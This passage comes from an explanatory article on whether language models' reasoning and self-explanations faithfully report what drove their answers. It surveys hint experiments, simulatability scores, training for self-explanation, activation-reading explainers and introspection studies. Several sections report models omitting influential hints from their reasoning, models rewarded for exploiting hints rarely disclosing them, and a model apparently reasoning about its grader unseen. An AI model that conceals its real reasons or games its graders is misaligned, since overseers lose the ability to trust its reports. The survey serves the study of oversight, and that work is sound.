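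A text can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and told it that somebody had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. The answer followed from the written steps, but the text didn't show where 0.8 really came from. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model changed its reasoning to reach them. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it reached the correct result whatever they suggested.

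### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's stated reasoning was faithful by altering it. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning was usually three to six sentences long.

In one experiment, researchers cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The science questions required less reasoning. The model got 96% of the easiest ones right with or without it, while reasoning raised its accuracy on algebra from 28% to 43%.

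In another experiment, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Mistakes had the most effect on largely the same tasks where cutting the reasoning short had mattered most.

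Lanham and colleagues also tested whether reasoning might help for reasons other than its content. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time that longer text gives the model probably doesn't explain the benefit. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on information hidden in the wording.

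Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning becomes less faithful as models grow, at least on such tasks. But they also pointed out that reasoning can be faithful even if the model had already settled on its conclusion. A student who knows at once that ice floats can still correctly explain that it floats because it is less dense than water. So if a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer, but the reasoning may still be true.

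Reasoning models also write text that isn't needed to reach their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' activations, which found that some models settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning as if they had not.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Experimenters can more easily check whether an explanation includes what influenced a model's answer if they already know one of the influences. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to the example questions. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and left the bias out.

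Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025 by inserting six types of hint into exam questions. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

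Young repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint expressed in words made the model switch to that answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in as few as 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, and as many as 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation.

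DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model since the earlier test. The 25% and 39% therefore depend on the hints and scoring method used. Young's own figures also changed a great deal with the scoring method.

| The prompt tells the model that... | Cases | Acknowledged, according to a language-model judge | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search followed by judges |
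|---|---|---|---|
| it chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| the question's data tags give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| an automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judge in the third column decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The method in the last column counted any match for phrases such as "professor said" as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to judges. Reasoning that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as independently calculated passes the keyword search, but a strict judge should reject it. Young concludes that models disclose social pressure less readily than rule-breaking. This holds only under the first scoring method,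 since the second gives the professor hint the highest acknowledgement rate.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence internally and suppress it in their answers. "Suppress" may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select one option and did not ask what had influenced them. Even so, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

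Models may also acknowledge harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these experiments mistake incomplete texts for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, and a short text has to leave most of it out. Failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove that the rest of the text is false.

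The study first reproduced the usual result with three small models, where at least 80% of the relevant reasoning texts did not mention the hint. It then replaced each of these texts with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%, so the model had been using the reasoning.

They also had the models answer each question 128 times to see whether any attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava see the increase with more attempts as evidence that models leave the hint out because their texts are selective. But a low rate of disclosure can produce the same increase. If a model mentions the hint in one attempt out of ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts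 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Users normally read only one attempt, which would leave out the hint nine times out of ten.

Zaman and Srivastava's third experiment separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% after its original reasoning. Adding the hint to the question while keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 25%, so the direct effect is 15 points. Removing the hint and substituting the reasoning that the model wrote when it had the hint raises the probability from 10% to 40%, so the indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 30 points. With the professor's hint, they found a reliable indirect effect for every small model and task, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

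This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. It doesn't show that the reasoning included the factors that mattered, because the cosine case would pass the same test. The 0.8 led to the answer of 4, and would have done so even if pasted into a prompt without the hint. A hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning, while the reader sees only an ordinary argument.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that every explanation leaves things out, but an omission matters when it leads readers to a false conclusion. If a model gives only chemical reasons for answering B, most readers will assume that it would have answered B without the professor's opinion. But the experimenters chose these cases because the model had answered differently without that hint. A doctor who relied on such an explanation would be wrong about what could change the model's diagnosis, even if every sentence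 about chemistry were true.

When a model's reasoning leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, it may be hard to say where the hint should have been mentioned. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, with no single sentence depending on it much. The paper proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to find where the hint takes effect.

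### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

The hint experiments are designed to catch failures. Mayne and colleagues instead applied their prediction standard to 18 models, including leading models of late 2025 such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, staff leaving a company and bank customers. They also decided whom a vehicle should hit in moral dilemmas.

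For the 7,000 pairs of cases, the researchers took most of the material from real records. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers and predicted the second answer from the first, with and without the explanation. The score, normalised simulatability gain, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

As an invented example, suppose the observers get 700 of 1,000 predictions right without explanations and 790 with them. Mistakes fall from 300 to 210, so the gain is 90/300, or 30%. With a more predictable model, they might get 900 right without explanations and 930 with them. Accuracy improves less, but the gain is still 30% because mistakes fall from 100 to 70.

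All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 28%. Size helped among the smallest models but made no clear difference among the leading ones.

Part of the gain comes from the observers' weaknesses. Without explanations, they too often expected a small change in the case to change the answer. One observer, Qwen 3 32B, made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. The two strongest observers made it less often to begin with, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A capable reader may therefore learn less from these explanations than the average observer did.

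An explanation can't achieve a 100% gain if the model answers the same question inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain as 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models actually gained about 35%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Some explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading, and they occurred in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and between 6% and 9% for the leading ones. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle would have required it to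 go straight on again, so the explanation had left out the deciding factor, the sex of the victims. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

Across all models, the average gain was 6% on the moral dilemmas and 43% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made the observers' predictions worse, with a gain of −30%. But the researchers found no general pattern of concealed prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not.

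They also compared explanations with the reasoning that Qwen 3 models had written before answering, and the explanations predicted the models' behaviour better. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722, so the observers may have found it easier to pick out what mattered in the explanations. In Young's experiment, the reasoning revealed more, because the hints appeared there. Which text a reader should consult therefore depends on whether she wants the main criteria or everything that might have played a part.

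### How both sets of results can be true

Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications. The applicant's income and debts determine the answer in 950 of them, and in the other 50 it depends on a note in the file that the branch manager likes the applicant. The model's explanation always cites income and debts, so it names the deciding factors 95% of the time, and an observer who reads it will predict most decisions well. A hint experiment would include only the 50 cases in which the note made the difference, and would show that the model never mentioned it.

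The real experiments differ in the same way. Mayne and colleagues used features that people normally cite for such decisions, like a patient's age. Turpin, Chen and Young inserted influences that should not have affected the model's decision, and kept the cases in which they did. Language models learn to explain decisions from human-written text, which often gives age as a reason for a diagnosis but rarely gives a leaked answer key as a reason for an exam answer. So a model's explanation is likely to be right when it decided for the usual reasons and wrong when it didn't. Mayne and colleagues' results for moral dilemmas fit this account, since people seldom give a victim's sex as their reason for a choice.

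Like other behavioural evidence, a good prediction score doesn't show that a text describes the model's internal steps, as the addition case makes clear. A hint experiment checks for only one influence, so it doesn't show that the rest of the text was false.

Mayne and colleagues think hint experiments are becoming less informative because newer models are harder to mislead. Young's results suggest this is not yet true of open models. His six types of hint led MiniMax-M2.5 to switch to the suggested wrong answer in an average of 20% of cases, and Qwen3.5-27B in 45%.

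### Is a model better placed than an outsider?

People also leave out influences that seem odd as reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain their behaviour often infer its causes from common beliefs about what influences such behaviour, rather than observing them, and that an outside observer with the same beliefs would give the same explanation.

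Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of people's reports depends on what they report and when. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can report the information she is attending to, but if she is asked later about causes, she has to reconstruct them. A model's reasoning and its later explanations differ in a similar way. But the cosine case shows that text written during the work can also mislead.

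Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers is easier to run on models than on people. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. If explanations contained only common beliefs, the replacements should have helped the observers as much as the originals. The table gives the average gain for the three best models in each family.

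| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from borrowed explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped more than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models have privileged access, meaning that they can describe their own computation better than outside models can. The Gemma models don't write out reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading it.

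But borrowed explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. Another model could therefore supply most of what the observers learned without access to the internals of the model it was explaining, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. The small remaining advantage need not come from anything like introspection either. Training might lead a model to overrate the importance of cholesterol both in its diagnoses and in what it writes about heart disease, and its explanations would then match its decisions better than another model's would. Barez and colleagues list privileged access among the field's hypotheses.

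### How far could people rely on written reasoning in 2026?

In its October 2025 document on the safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote, "Unfortunately, we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." Mayne and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, quoted this in 2026 and added that safety methods based on overseeing reasoning therefore lacked empirical grounding. They proposed their measure to address this, but warned that an average may not be enough where a single failure could be serious.

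A model's written reasoning can be useful for supervision without being fully faithful. As Young describes it, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued that the reasoning need not match the model's computation exactly, as long as it correlates with the behaviour a supervisor is worried about. If a model writes that it is going to exploit a flaw in a test, the supervisor can act on that even if the text leaves other things out.

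A model's silence about an influence is much weaker evidence. Even the model that acknowledged hints most often in Young's experiment failed to mention them in about one in ten of the cases where they had changed its answer. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they don't know whether their results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasons. Researchers can check a suspected influence without trusting the model's account by removing it from the prompt and running the model again, but this works only for influences that someone has thought to test.

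## Can a model be trained to report its own computation?

Language models learn to explain decisions from human-written text, which doesn't describe the models' own computation, but researchers can supply examples that do. They can remove a hint from thousands of prompts, record when the model's answer changes, and train the model to report whether removing the hint changed its answer. But even after this training, the model's reports may be no more accurate than an outsider's predictions.

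### Training on the results of experiments

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) take two copies of a model. They keep one, the target, fixed and train the other, the explainer, to answer three kinds of question about the target. The answers used for training come from outside analysis.

- What makes a feature active? The answers are published labels for features found by sparse autoencoders. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the label "city names".
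- What would patching change? The target reads "Paris is the capital of", with some activations swapped in from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what.
- Which part of the input mattered? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

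For a question about a feature, the training program inserts the feature's direction, v, into the explainer at the point where a word would normally enter. It then adjusts the explainer's weights to make the known label, E, more likely, by minimising the average of

−log p(E | v, layer)

Li and colleagues tested several explainers on Llama-3.1-8B. For features left out of training, a language model judged how closely each description matched the known label. Full activations mix many features and have no labels, so a simulator used the description to predict how strongly the activation's direction would respond to each word of a text. This score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, multiplied by 100.

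| Explainer | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the series | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, larger | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| The target itself, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

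The trained copy beat the method that looks up the most similar feature, so it learned more than a list of labels. The gain was much smaller on full activations, where the untrained target already scored 43.3.

The published labels contain errors, and the copy's descriptions of new features received slightly higher simulator scores than the labels did. But an explainer trained on labels can learn any mistake that the labelling method makes consistently. Questions about patching and hints avoid this problem because the correct answer is whatever the target did.

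For those questions, Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the target. Its trained copy predicted the result of patching exactly in 64.0% of cases and the effect of removing a hint in 83.4%. A trained Llama-3.1-8B was right in 54.1% and 58.1% of cases, and Qwen3-8B without training was right in 5.0% and 8.9%. The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half.

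### Self-knowledge or similarity?

Li and colleagues see these results as evidence for privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can. The comparison with Qwen3-8B supports this claim, but the one with Llama-3-8B does not, because Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target and explained the target's features as well as a copy of the target did.

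Similarity between the models explains the results better. Llama-3-8B presumably encodes information much as its successor does, so it can read the successor's activations with little translation. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's. Llama-3.1-70B's score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when they trained the translation between the two models in advance, although this gave it access to nothing new.

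*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the advantage to the architecture, since a model already works in its own representational space, while another model has to align with that space. It finds no evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which develops one explainer for several models, also treats self-explanation as easier for this architectural reason.

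The copy's 25-point lead on hints may come from sharing most of the target's knowledge. The copy can predict what the target would answer without the hint because it would probably give the same answer itself. Translation can't explain this lead, because both explainers receive the question and the hint as ordinary text.

This isn't introspection by a stricter definition. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires a model's way of learning about its internal states to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Anyone who can run the target can delete the hint and see what the target answers, which is more accurate than asking the explainer and takes about as much computation.

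The trained copy can still save work on questions that take longer to answer by experiment. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations. Qwen3-8B reached 46% of its final score, which was much lower than Llama's.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the explainer but not the target. Their system is closer to Diederich's separate explanation component, except that his could rely on labelled units and theirs has to learn what the target's activations mean.

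### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

The questions about hints also specify which influence the explainer should consider. A user who doesn't suspect a hint needs an explanation that mentions it unprompted. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train models to give such explanations.

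1. The model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. It has to say whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit.
2. The program inserts a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and asks again. If the answer changes, the word was influential.
3. The model writes 16 explanations of its answer to the altered question.
4. An explanation earns 1 point if it mentions an influential word or leaves out one that had no influence, and 0 points otherwise.
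5. The program adjusts the model's weights to favour explanations that scored above the average for their group.

Cheah and colleagues evaluate the result with Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. In an invented example, 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | a = 40 | b = 10 |
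| Did not change the answer | c = 10 | d = 40 |

Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The numerator is 1,600 − 100 = 1,500 and the denominator is 2,500, so the score is 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion would get a perfect score on a test that included only the influential ones. On this measure, its numerator would be zero, and Cheah and colleagues count its score as zero.

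Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B separately on random words and on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". With hints, the scores rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, 0.664 would mean that about 83 of 100 explanations were right about the hint. With random words, the scores reached 0.536 and 0.404, respectively. The models also did well on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on, with a best score of 0.691.

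The models did much worse when the kind of insertion changed. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, equivalent to about 59 correct explanations in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Training on hints did not help Llama with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. A model that has learned to mention a teacher's opinion may therefore still leave out an influence that was not part of its training.

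Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, teaching the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. With random words, training raised the correlation between these answers and the truth from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. Although the models had learned to detect influence, they had not learned to disclose it when asked to explain a decision, and often gave generic replies, such as that the word had not affected the decision.

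Supervised training on example explanations can improve a model's own explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's verdict, then trained the model to name that word. When a 13-billion-parameter model judged the sentiment of short texts, blanking out the word it named changed its verdict 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. That is close to the rate of about 30% for words found by blanking out each one in turn. Models trained to name a word also became better at editing a text to reverse their verdict.

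Some of the evidence from Cheah and colleagues calls for caution. For hints, they report the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both supervised and reinforcement learning, so one pair may be a copying error. Their program also identifies mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, so it counts "the word 'secretly' did not affect my decision" as a mention but may miss a paraphrase that correctly describes the influence.

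The influence labels also came from the model before training. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the trained model may no longer respond to the same insertions. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much its decisions had changed, and part of the improvement could come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels.

### Explainers that read activations

Other explainers take the target's activations as input and describe them in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, trains a modified copy of the target on about a million examples to answer questions about the target's activations. In one test, the oracle had to use a model's activations to name a word the model had been trained to keep secret. According to Anthropic's summary, oracles can do such tasks even though they learn only from the model before it acquired the secret.

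*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two models together. A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The verbalizer's reward increases as the reconstruction error falls. This works much like a sparse autoencoder, except that the activation is represented by a paragraph instead of a list of features.

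While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about how somebody would grade it, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) cite this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* as an example of what the method can reveal. They also warn that a verbalizer can earn a high reward by repeating the text the target has just read, because the repeated text also helps the reconstructor.

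We may therefore learn nothing new about the target from a correct description. Suppose an explainer receives the target's activations on a text about the United States and outputs "The currency is the dollar." The target may have retrieved that fact, or the explainer may have recovered only the words "United States" from the activations and added the currency from what it learned in training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) by giving an explainer only the text. The questions covered six subjects, such as currencies and the sports athletes play. The table shows the average share of correct answers for two methods of reading activations and for the text alone.

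| Model | Trained to read activations | Activations inserted without training | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, neither method did better than answering from the text, so a high score on such a benchmark is not evidence that an explainer has read the target's knowledge. Researchers also trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. For currencies, 82% of these answers were correct, compared with 79% for the explainer that read the activations directly. When the explainer knew facts that the target did not, it often reported its own knowledge as the target's.

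*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also found that many of the oracles' apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text. Their answers were often too vague to disprove, and when pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training and made the oracles easier to use, but described the gain in capability as marginal.

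According to Bazzani and Mossing, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is the most important negative result because many requests for an explanation are largely about the effects of such edits.

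Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test in which Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one more with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge decided from a description of the model's activations whether the mark had caused the error. The judge's performance improved early in the autoencoders' training, but neither longer training nor a better design improved it further.

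They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. This is plausible, because the activations record one run and the question is about another. In the network with weights of 2, 2 and 1, someone who sees only that the sum is 5 would need to know the first input's weight, or run the network again, to tell what would happen without that input.

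Reading activations has a clearer advantage when they contain information that the transcript doesn't, such as secrets the model learned in later training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats this as the only situation in which a monitor with access to the activations can outperform one that reads the transcript. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders were much better at identifying what had changed in training that taught a model secrets than an agent that could only question the model.

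A model may also fail to use information that its activations contain. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so a capable outside model may not need the activations even for these tasks.

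### Can a model notice its own internal state?

These explainers receive activations that a researcher has extracted. For a model to introspect without this help, its internal state has to influence its report through its ordinary processing. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, gave a modest example. They asked a model to write a sentence and use the sentence to judge whether the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection because the temperature had influenced the sentence and the sentence had influenced the answer.

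Song and colleagues object that a person who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever isn't introspecting. They repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for "factual" or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Overall, the models did no better than chance, and they were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

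This result was almost inevitable. Software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores for the next word, so the network can infer the setting only from the words already chosen, which anyone can read. The test shows that a model can appear to introspect when it is only judging its own text, but it doesn't show whether a model can report states that the network itself computes.

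In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested such states by inserting them into a Claude model. To find a direction for "all caps", he recorded the model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. He then added this direction to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model immediately answered that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. Without an injection, it answered that it noticed nothing.

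The timing matters because the injection hadn't yet affected any text from which the model could have inferred the concept. But Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey also warns that the models may have made up other details, such as the thought feeling "overly intense".

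Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output, and the model must register the state internally before reporting it. His experiments support the first three conditions in some cases, but the evidence for the fourth is only indirect. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried a 1 when adding fails the first condition because it is inaccurate.

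Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to having a model explain its own output. He put the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and asked about it afterwards. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's account therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not just on the text. But a report can depend on the right internal states and still be wrong about what caused the output. Lindsey had written the word both times, so the injection turned a correct account into a false one.

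### Which internal states can a model put into words?

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the states that a model is ready to talk about in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measure how a small change in the activations at one layer, h, would affect the final layer at the same word and all later ones. Averaging over many positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix for each layer:

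J = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later word) / ∂h(this layer, this word)

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, these words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

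Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at any time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of them, and find that it contains only a small part of what the model represents. According to Anthropic's summary, a model that can't use its J-space still produces fluent text and recalls simple facts, but loses its higher-order abilities. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent.

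If this is right, a model has internal access to some of the concepts it reasons with, but much of its other processing never takes a form it could report. The parallel steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition may be an example of this unreportable processing, though this is a guess. The method also misses some reportable states, because it covers only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

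A list of active words is also not a full explanation. In a model trained to satisfy biases in the program that scored its answers, the method revealed the words "reward" and "bias". That would give an auditor good reason to investigate, but only an intervention on the states behind those words could show whether they determined a particular answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that training a model's reports can change its decisions. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and suppressing the concepts that the training had added to the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

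Training can make a model's explanations match its decisions either by making the explanations more accurate or by changing the decisions to fit the explanations. Someone who only wants a trustworthy model may welcome either change. But an auditor who wants to know why a model rejected a loan applicant needs to keep that model fixed, as Li, Guo and colleagues did with their target model.

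## Do built-in concepts and symbolic programs make explanations faithful?

Designers can make a network's every decision pass through a description, instead of training the network to describe its decisions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) presents networks that first predict a list of concepts chosen by people, then predict the output from that list alone. One of the tasks was grading arthritis in knee X-rays. A radiologist using such a model can see whether it predicted a bone spur and find out what grade it would give without one.

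### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns the input x into a score for each concept. The second, f, turns the scores into the output:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

As in Diederich's networks, certain units have names, but here the network learns from examples when to activate them. Training requires inputs labelled with both the true concepts, c, and the correct output, y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

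- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the output from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, by minimising the total over all examples of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

L_Y measures the error in the output, L_C measures the error in each concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept error. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network.

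Suppose f calculates the grade as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.9 × spurs, and g scores a knee 2 for narrowing of the joint and 1 for spurs. The grade is 2.1. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The grade falls to 1.2. "Without the spur, the model would have predicted 1.2" is true by construction, because the image affects the grade only through the scores. But the statement describes only the model. If a model used swelling to predict arthritis, lowering the swelling score would lower the grade, but reducing a patient's swelling might not affect the arthritis.

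Koh and colleagues used ten concepts for about 36,000 knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Arthritis grades ran from 0 to 3. The X-ray errors are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong bird species | Error in X-ray concepts | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
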